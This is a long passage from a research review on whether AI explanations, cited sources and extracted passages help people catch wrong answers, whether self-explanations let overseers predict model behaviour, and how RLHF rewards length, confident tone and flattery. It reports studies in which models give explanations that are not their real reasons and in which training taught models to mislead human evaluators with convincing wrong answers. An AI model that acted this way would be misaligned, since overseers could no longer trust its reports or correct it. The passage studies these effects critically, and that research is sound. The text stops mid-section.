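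Sources were the only addition that raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Reasons raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. When people had both sources and reasons, they accepted 77% of wrong answers, about as many as when they had neither. They could still tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as with sources alone, but they were more willing to accept answers in general, which cancelled nearly all of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers that sources alone had produced.

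Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. Part of that gap may be due to other differences between people who check sources and people who don't. Some participants took the presence of links as a sign that an answer was reliable, and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it offered none. This habit helped them because the researchers' links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, but it would work badly with a system that attaches a link to every answer.

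Reasons did help in one situation, when they contradicted the answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that could not both be true. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by themselves and were not assigned at random, so those three questions may have been easier. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of error in this set, but most readers either missed it or accepted the answer anyway.

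### Passages from the text, or a model's account of it

Instead of linking to a source, a system can show the relevant passage beside the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with an explanation from a language model. They asked 162 people to check 15 facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what threatens the species. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the whole article. Another had the three paragraphs that a standard search method picked for sharing the most distinctive words with the answer. The last group had a model's explanation but not the article.

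The paper shows in a chart how often each group recognised the wrong facts, but does not print the averages. With 30% of the facts wrong, the overall acceptance rate and the share of correct decisions (accuracy) give false acceptance:

false acceptance = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right facts accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
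| Wrong facts accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.2 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

People who relied on the explanation missed about 60% of the errors, three times as many as people who read the passages. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their share of correct decisions, because most of the facts were right and readers of the explanation accepted nearly all of those. If half the facts had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong facts at the same rates, they would have decided correctly 82% of the time with the article or the passages and 69% of the time with the explanation.

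The values of d′ are close together, although the last one is imprecise because an acceptance rate of 98% is so close to the maximum. The explanation seems to have done harm mainly by making people more willing to accept answers. They had some reason to be, because the instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. People naturally give weight to a second opinion that agrees with the first. But the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer, and it only sometimes objected to a wrong one. An organisation would mislead its overseers in the same way if it presented a justification to them as a check.

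The search for passages used the words of the answer. If the answer named a place that the article never mentioned, the passages could not contain it, and the reader could notice that it was missing. This method is weaker when support for a right answer is spread across the article. People with passages rejected about 16% of the right facts, more than either of the other groups. The three groups judged simple facts, such as a location, about equally accurately. For lists and summaries, readers of the explanation did significantly worse than readers of the whole article.

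That experiment replaced the evidence with an explanation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept the evidence available and varied the explanation. It gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two documents the AI had used were one click away on the same page. People chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

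People accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39% when they saw reasons for the verdict, and 32% when they saw what made the AI more or less certain. These differences were not significant, and d′, which measures how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, was about 1.0 in all three groups. So reasons need not raise false acceptance by much when readers can see the evidence.

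Readers given an explanation used less of that evidence, however. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. The reasons saved them some reading, with no measurable harm in this experiment. This depends on the explanation reporting the documents accurately, because a reader who opens only one document cannot notice if the other is misquoted.

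All but 3 of the 208 people opened at least one document, a very different result from the one for Theta's links. Having the text on the same page probably made much of the difference, although the tasks differed too. People who open a document may still not read it critically. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants guessed how reliable a document was by whether it included statistics. One wrote that they sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the page showed whether the sources were respectable.

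More detailed evidence can also go unused. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the papers and marks those without support. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with the new interface, but they changed the text no more than they did with ordinary citations. They were short of time and found the screen cluttered. The amount of editing is a crude measure, because changing one word can fix a serious error, but the result is a reason not to treat lower trust as evidence of better checking.

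### Text with no usable content

If reasons make people readier to accept answers, the cause could be their content or merely their presence. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tried to separate the two with what they called "placebic" information, after the placebo pill. In their best-known experiment, someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. This worked about as well as a real reason when the request was small but not when it was larger, which suggests that people pay attention to a reason's content when more is at stake.

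In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI explanations of a statistical model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same language models that had written the explanations, so the results are at most a hint about people. Every reader saw the forecast and the figures behind it, and in some conditions they also saw a prose explanation of those figures. In earlier work, such explanations had scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities like plausibility and coherence.

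The study had five tasks. The second was the same as the first but added a group that read the prose for a different week.

| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose | Confidence without prose (1–5) | Confidence with prose (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 42% | 39% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Same task, with a placebo group | 45% | 48% (placebo 46%) | 3.81 | 3.95 (placebo 3.90) |
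| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53% | 58% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Judge the error after studying five examples | 36% | 40% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Spot forecasts based on corrupted data | 30% | 15% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The prose did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit on some of them.

Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that prose inflates confidence whatever its content, but their evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. Only one comparison showed a clear rise: in the placebo task, readers were more confident with the real prose than with no prose (p = 0.002). The rise with placebo prose just missed significance (p = 0.051), and in the first task, adding prose to the figures did not significantly raise confidence. The rises were also small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The placebo result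 is still odd, because the placebo prose described a different week from the figures beside it, and a reader who compared the two should have become less confident.

The last task gave the clearest result. The researchers altered the past consumption figures so that they no longer suited the season, with unusually low use in cold weeks and high use in warm ones. The forecasting model then made new forecasts from these figures, and the language models wrote new prose about them. The prose described the altered figures as if they made sense. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the prose and 15% with it.

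The prose also made readers slightly better at recognising sound forecasts, raising their accuracy from 95% to 98%. It roughly tripled the odds that a reader would call a forecast reliable, whether or not the forecast was sound. If calling a forecast reliable counts as accepting it, readers could tell good forecasts from bad ones about equally well with and without the prose (d′ was about 1.1 in each case), but the prose made them readier to accept both kinds (c fell from about −1.1 to −1.6). The same happened to people who read a model's explanation instead of the news article.

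### When reasons give the reader something to check

Reasons can also make people considerably better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 20 saw only the model's answers. Another group also saw one or two sentences from the model on each answer option, summarising the option and describing how it related to the argument.

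With these comments, students accepted 89% of the AI's right answers, up from 63%. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer themselves in 48% of cases, up from 28%. If the comments had only made students more willing to accept the AI's answers, the second figure would have fallen, so the comments must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups were small, and the paper prints identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, one of which is probably a copying mistake. But overall accuracy rose substantially, from 49% to 73%. With explanations written by experts, it was 56%.

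Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

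The logic questions and the puzzles involved different models, so the contrast may not be due to the type of task. If it is, one plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A student who reads that option C merely restates a premise can compare the two. Comments on every option also discuss the right answer when the AI has chosen another. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the people judging multiple-choice answers often lacked the knowledge to check a reason at all.

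Added text that a reader cannot test can still do harm by supplying a story. It connects the facts to the answer so that the answer seems to follow, as the shadow on the X-ray seemed to lead to pneumonia. A fluent model can usually write such a story for a wrong answer too. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × P(text | right answer) / P(text | wrong answer)

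How much a text should change a reader's confidence in an answer depends on the probability of seeing the text if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If a model produces a convincing argument for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a convincing argument should raise that chance only to 72%. If a search finds a supporting passage for 85% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, finding one should raise the chance from 70% to 91%, and finding none should lower it to 30%.

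The instructions given to a model therefore matter as much as the kind of text it produces. A model that must defend every answer will do so whether the answer is right or wrong, so the existence of a defence is no evidence that the answer is right. Only the quality of the defence can be informative, and only to a reader able to judge it. The same is true of objections from a model that must always object. An objection is stronger evidence of an error if the model is allowed to report that it found none and does so mainly when the answer is right.

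A passage also helps an auditor who reads the file months later, because she can compare it with the answer without repeating the model's work. A link may by then lead to a page that has changed or disappeared, so the file should contain the passage itself and enough surrounding text to reveal an exception in the next sentence.

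## Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do next

Auditors check a few dozen cases and must then decide whether to approve a system that will handle thousands, so they often need to predict how the model would answer in cases they haven't checked. A passage from a statute can show an auditor whether one answer about a tenant was right, but not what the model would have answered if the tenant had owed rent or signed a different lease. Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps with such predictions.

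### How a simulation test works

In a forward simulation test, a reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Prose explanations make this too easy because they can give away the answer, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes. Someone who reads "the notice gave only 30 days, so it is invalid" can predict that the model answered "invalid" without understanding the model. In a counterfactual simulation test, the reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to an altered question.

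Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test with 28 volunteers and explanations by GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. One trial, adapted from an example in their instructions, goes like this:

1. The participant reads a yes/no question, such as whether people in Brazil commonly speak Chinese, and learns that a "robot" (GPT-4) answered no.
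2. She reads an altered question, such as whether they commonly speak Portuguese. She rates from 1 to 5 how confident she is that she can work out the robot's answer, predicts yes or no, and writes a sentence or two about how she decided. If she has no idea, she must guess.
3. She repeats step 2 with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer in front of her.
4. The researchers compare her predictions with what GPT-4 actually answered to the altered question.

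A prediction counts as right if it matches GPT-4's answer, even if that answer is false, so people were told to set aside their own opinions. The benefit of the explanation is accuracy in step 3 minus accuracy in step 2.

### Much more confidence, slightly more accuracy

With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results by type of altered question, with 100 questions per type.

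| What was different in the altered question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity word, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| A synonym or broader term for the key word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Extra facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| A reversed assumption ("If A were not B but C…") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
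| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |

The first three types often left the question almost the same, so people did well by predicting the same answer again, and explanations could add little. When the new question reversed an assumption, people did worse than chance. They evidently had the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would react, and its explanations did little to correct it. One participant, asked whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, noticed that the explanation held only "if all conditions align" and that the new question had changed a condition. The explanation didn't indicate what GPT-4 would do in that case. The results in the last three rows are more surprising, because people were close to chance even though the researchers had told the models to write follow-up questions whose answers could be confidently guessed from the first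 answer.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models. For people, the sample is too small to support this. They made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 with explanations, a gain of about 2 percentage points. If all the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. Because the same people predicted twice, the comparison is more precise if few predictions changed, but a net gain of 15 would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 60 of the 700 did. Everyone also saw the explanation on their second look at the question, and a second look may help by itself. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect small effects.

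A second look might also explain some of the rise in confidence, but a rise of more than a point on a five-point scale is hard to attribute to chance. These readers felt they understood GPT-4 far better than their predictions showed, like the jurors who felt sure they understood "beyond reasonable doubt". Most were students who often used language models, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

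Participants' written reasons suggest that people predicted best when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. For instance, one participant worked out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed school lunches because it had mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheap lunches. In other cases, a persuasive detail turned a right prediction into a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, but the comparison had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

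### A gain for every model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result from a much larger test. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. The altered inputs were mostly other cases from the same real datasets that differed in one or two features, such as age or cholesterol. Five language models predicted the models' answers for 7,000 pairs of cases, both with and without seeing the explanation.

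Mayne and colleagues report a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the net share of wrong predictions that the explanations corrected. If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed 10 of the 30 errors per 100 predictions, a normalised gain of 33%. A negative value means the explanations made predictions less accurate. The gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

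The same formula gives about 5% for the people in Hong and Roth's study, though the tasks were very different. Normalising helps readers compare results from hard and easy tests, but it can make a small effect look large. An improvement from 95% to 96% is a normalised gain of 20%, so a reader needs both the raw and the normalised figures.

No explanation could achieve a normalised gain of 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

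Gains also varied widely around the average. The gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved into the men. For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

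Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model knows something about itself that other models do not. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain from explanations fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from between 30% and 36% to between 28% and 33%. The drop was consistent across all five families, and they take it as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of how any capable model would weigh the case. Such an account is probably least useful when a model has a quirk that others don't share, which is what an auditor most needs to find.

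Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar result with questions about short passages of text. When GPT-5 mini read the step-by-step reasoning of a Llama 3 model, it predicted that model's exact answers 24.0 percentage points more often. The same reasoning improved its predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

That experiment also compared explanation formats, and fluency mattered little. A feature-attribution method picked out the part of the passage that had most influenced the answer. Putting the most influential sentence into a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. When GPT-4o mini turned the attribution results into one fluent sentence, the improvement was only about 2 points. Showing single influential words without their sentence barely helped. Justifications that the models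 wrote after answering added 3 to 4 points, far less than step-by-step reasoning. In the earlier study with yes/no questions, however, step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help language-model readers more than justifications did. An organisation should therefore not assume that the best format for one task will be the best for another.

### Explanations that mislead good predictors

*Would this change your answer?* examines unexpected mistakes in ordinary conversations and other behaviour that is harder to sum up in a sentence than a rule for classifying patients by a few features. In one conversation, the model Gemma 3 described code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its description gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function actually produces numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the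 researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A reader who knew that the names had caused the mistake could have predicted that changing them would make it less frequent.

The researchers collected thousands of such cases. Five language models of varying ability read each conversation, with or without the model's explanation of its behaviour, and predicted whether a particular edit would change that behaviour. Explanations from ordinary models did not help any of the five. The researchers then trained two models on explanations drawn from their own experiments. The trained models' explanations improved the weakest predictors' accuracy but reduced the strongest predictors' accuracy. These explanations gave specific causes with confidence, but the causes were often wrong. The strongest predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so relying on a wrong explanation could hurt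 their accuracy more.

In a related test, the researchers added a user's opinion to questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, then asked one of these models, Qwen3-8B, why it had answered as it did. Before training, its explanations named the user's opinion as a cause in about 1% of cases. After training, they did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of those where it had not. The model had learned to give a specific cause, but not to recognise whether that cause had affected its answer.

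Training the same model to answer a direct question worked better. When asked whether its answer would change if the user's opinion were removed, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the answer would change and 9% of the cases where it would not. With other kinds of hint, the figures were 83% and 53%, so the method is far from dependable. Still, an auditor who knows which change she wants to test may learn more from a direct question than from a general explanation. If she has access to the system, she can make the change and run the system again.

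The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed. This is plausible, since a model that sorts patients by age and cholesterol has few possible reasons to choose from, while a long conversation contains hundreds. In one such conversation, Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and reasoned that *Phineas and Ferb* was a good choice because it had been a big hit. The model chose it in all 30 attempts when it was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last. Anyone who believed the stated reason would have expected the order to make no difference.

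### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers can also make wrong predictions from a true explanation if they apply it to things it does not cover. Xuan, Small and colleagues call this over-interpretation in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024). They tested it on 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations were charts, diagrams and short texts about two simple statistical models of disease risk. The researchers could be certain that every explanation was accurate because anyone with the right training could read these models directly.

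For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a bar chart of how much each measurement counts in the model shows whether glucose counts most, but not whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

On statements that the explanations settled, people were right 85% of the time with a plot of how two measurements affect the prediction, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a text describing a change that would alter the result, and 50% with the model itself. On statements that the explanations left open, their best score was 39%, with the text, and the other three scores were significantly lower. Random guessing among the three options would score 33%. People who did well on the settled statements did no better than others on the open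 ones. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who treated an open statement as settled were more confident than those who recognised that it was open.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are easier to misread. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that people over-interpret explanations in general. The model itself was the hardest to understand, but people did not misread it significantly less often than the bar chart or the plot. The low scores may also partly reflect a reluctance to choose "cannot infer". On average, people chose it for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the correct answer for four. An overseer may well be just as reluctant to conclude that an explanation doesn't answer her question.

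Prose explanations can lead readers to make the same mistake. The participant who read about mail carriers treated one comparison as a guide to how GPT-4 judges jobs in general. In the car dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation even presented its reason as a principle, so a reader could reasonably expect it to apply when the groups were swapped.

Explanations can also mislead by omission. Hong and Roth based several of their altered questions on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, one of which is to give as much information as the purpose requires. If people expect a model's explanations to follow this rule, they may conclude that a factor left out of an explanation played no part in the decision. For example, if the explanation for a rejected loan mentions the applicant's high debts but not her postcode, they may assume that the postcode didn't matter. Xuan and colleagues suggest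 stating an explanation's limits. The loan explanation could include a note that it covers only the main reason and that other details may also have affected the decision. This would discourage the wrong conclusion, but an auditor would still need another way to find out whether the postcode mattered.

### Can language models replace human readers?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so a developer comparing 20 explanation formats would like to use language models as the readers instead. Most of the studies in this section used them, as did Lukassen and colleagues in their work on electricity forecasts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* justifies the practice by citing earlier evidence that scores from model readers correlate with people's ratings of how useful explanations are, but those ratings are a poor guide to how well people predict what a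 model will do.

Hong and Roth had a language model make predictions for the same questions as their 28 volunteers. The model agreed with the volunteers 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% of the time with explanations. Two readers who are right 61% and 80% of the time would agree on 57% of yes/no questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. The model therefore seems to have shared few of the volunteers' particular mistakes, which are the ones a test of misleading wording is meant to find.

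Explanations helped the language models far more than they helped people. Accuracy on the full set of questions rose by about 30 points for the weaker GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1, compared with 2 for people. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because people had to answer, while the models could decline and each refusal counted as an error. When GPT-3.5 read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, the share of questions it attempted rose from 52% to 85%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84.3% to 85.5%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from 68% to 81%, a gain of 13 points instead of 30 but still much larger than the gain for people.

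A language model may also make good predictions without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a smaller model would classify texts, for instance whether it would label a short biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. The smaller model was wrong on exactly half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they knew only the category names, so they must have matched at least 40% of the smaller model's errors without seeing an explanation or even an example of its behaviour.

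Explanations then added little, and their quality hardly mattered. One method's explanation for "dentist" listed academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that category, while another's listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both methods had the same average score, 71.2%. Telling the language models to imitate the smaller model generally lowered their scores.

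Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a predictor has to work out what each label means. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut, called label leakage. They made up an explanation that revealed what each label meant, for example that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It contained no information about how the smaller model made its decisions, yet it scored higher than every genuine method. Replacing the names inside the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a description can also reveal what a label means.

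Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include a large share of the model's errors in the test, because these distinguish its behaviour from the right answers.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that genuine explanations beat it.
- Use several language models as readers, prefer the more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as statistical significance.
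- Choose new or difficult tasks that the readers cannot easily solve by themselves.

Their readers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations. But more capable models are not necessarily more like people. In *Would this change your answer?*, the same explanations helped weak readers and harmed strong ones, so which format ranks highest could depend on the reader. Developers would have to check any ranking by language models against human overseers' predictions on some of the same questions. They would also have to ask the overseers how confident they were, because the largest effect in Hong and Roth's human study was on confidence, which a score based only on a language model's predictions would not have measured.

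## How training comes to favour persuasive wording

Language models already stand in for human readers when developers train a system, and their scores shape how it writes. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model that can already follow instructions and has three steps:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The raters are people or other language models.
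2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to predict these choices.
3. The system writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step usually assumes that the chance of raters choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

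An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. In the third step, training maximises the score minus a penalty for writing too differently from the original model.

The scores do not record why raters chose an answer. Suppose raters pick a right answer over an equally long wrong one 60% of the time, because they often can't tell which is right, and also pick the longer of two equally right answers 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to give about 0.4 points each for being right and for being longer. Writing more is easier than getting hard questions right, so the system can raise its score mainly by writing more, whether or not its answers are right.

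### Rewards for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward came from answers getting longer. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences and compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Source of preferences | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
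|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing answers to general questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on technical forums | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Machine-generated preferences between chat replies | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the three sets of questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56%, 59% and 64% of cases. After ordinary training, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text than the length-only training did, but won only 48% of comparisons.

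The raters had only a slight preference for longer answers. Yet on the general questions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, and the model predicted the raters' choices only 61.5% of the time.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Raters also respond to tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

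Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores that other raters gave. This does not prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. But a reward model trained on such scores would learn to reward an assertive tone either way.

*Relying on the Unreliable* also tested how a reward model scores the opening phrases of answers. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. By the formula above, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. Raters' actual choices in the model's training data were much less lopsided, with hedges appearing in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked hedges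 rather than liked certainty. The gap may have been exaggerated because the reward model scored openings without an answer, which are unusual inputs.

The models' wording fits this account. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before RLHF, and the reverse afterwards.

### What newer reward models favour

Reward models favour some wording that does not appeal to people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then compared reward models' preferences with the majority choice of three people. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's. AI judges chose the flattering version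 about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

The preference for jargon in the training data was again small. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose it 54.4% of the time. A system trained on such scores may therefore write in the difficult language that jurors struggle with, even though most readers would prefer plainer wording.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the strongest available. All five gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure". The models were also worse at picking right answers over wrong ones when the right answer was hedged.

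The results for length were different. The oldest of the five reward models, which had scored hedges low in *Relying on the Unreliable*, still rewarded long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove this bias, had the opposite bias. They were more likely to score a wrong answer above a right one if the right one was long.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

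*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects the people who judge a model's answers. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged story answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. Everyone earned more for correct judgements. The story experiment used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies.

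| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Rise in overall acceptance (points) | Rise in evaluators' error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 | 14.4 |

The models themselves barely improved at the tasks. If the share of right answers stayed the same, the last two columns show where the extra acceptance went. Accepting one more right answer raises acceptance and lowers errors, while accepting one more wrong answer raises both. So, for every 100 answers:

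extra right answers accepted = (rise in acceptance − rise in errors) / 2

extra wrong answers accepted = (rise in acceptance + rise in errors) / 2

Evaluators accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong answers in the three cases. They accepted about 5 fewer right answers in the first case, about 1 more in the second and about the same number in the third. The training therefore made evaluators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just readier to accept answers.

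RLHF made the models more misleading partly because it removed signs of error that readers use. Before RLHF, the model that answered questions about stories often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for wrong answers. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote, which were much like the tests used as the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less.

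The story results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories at all. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right.

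Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone do not explain the original result. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

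In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that many companies also cut long inputs, and that real raters have no time to check long documents. This fairly describes some training, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning the cuts. The story figures are best read as showing what can happen when neither the system nor the reward model can find the right answer.

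Training can also make statements less informative when the system does have the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant built on Llama 3 8B. Its private information showed that a product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. The researchers compared its claims before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction:

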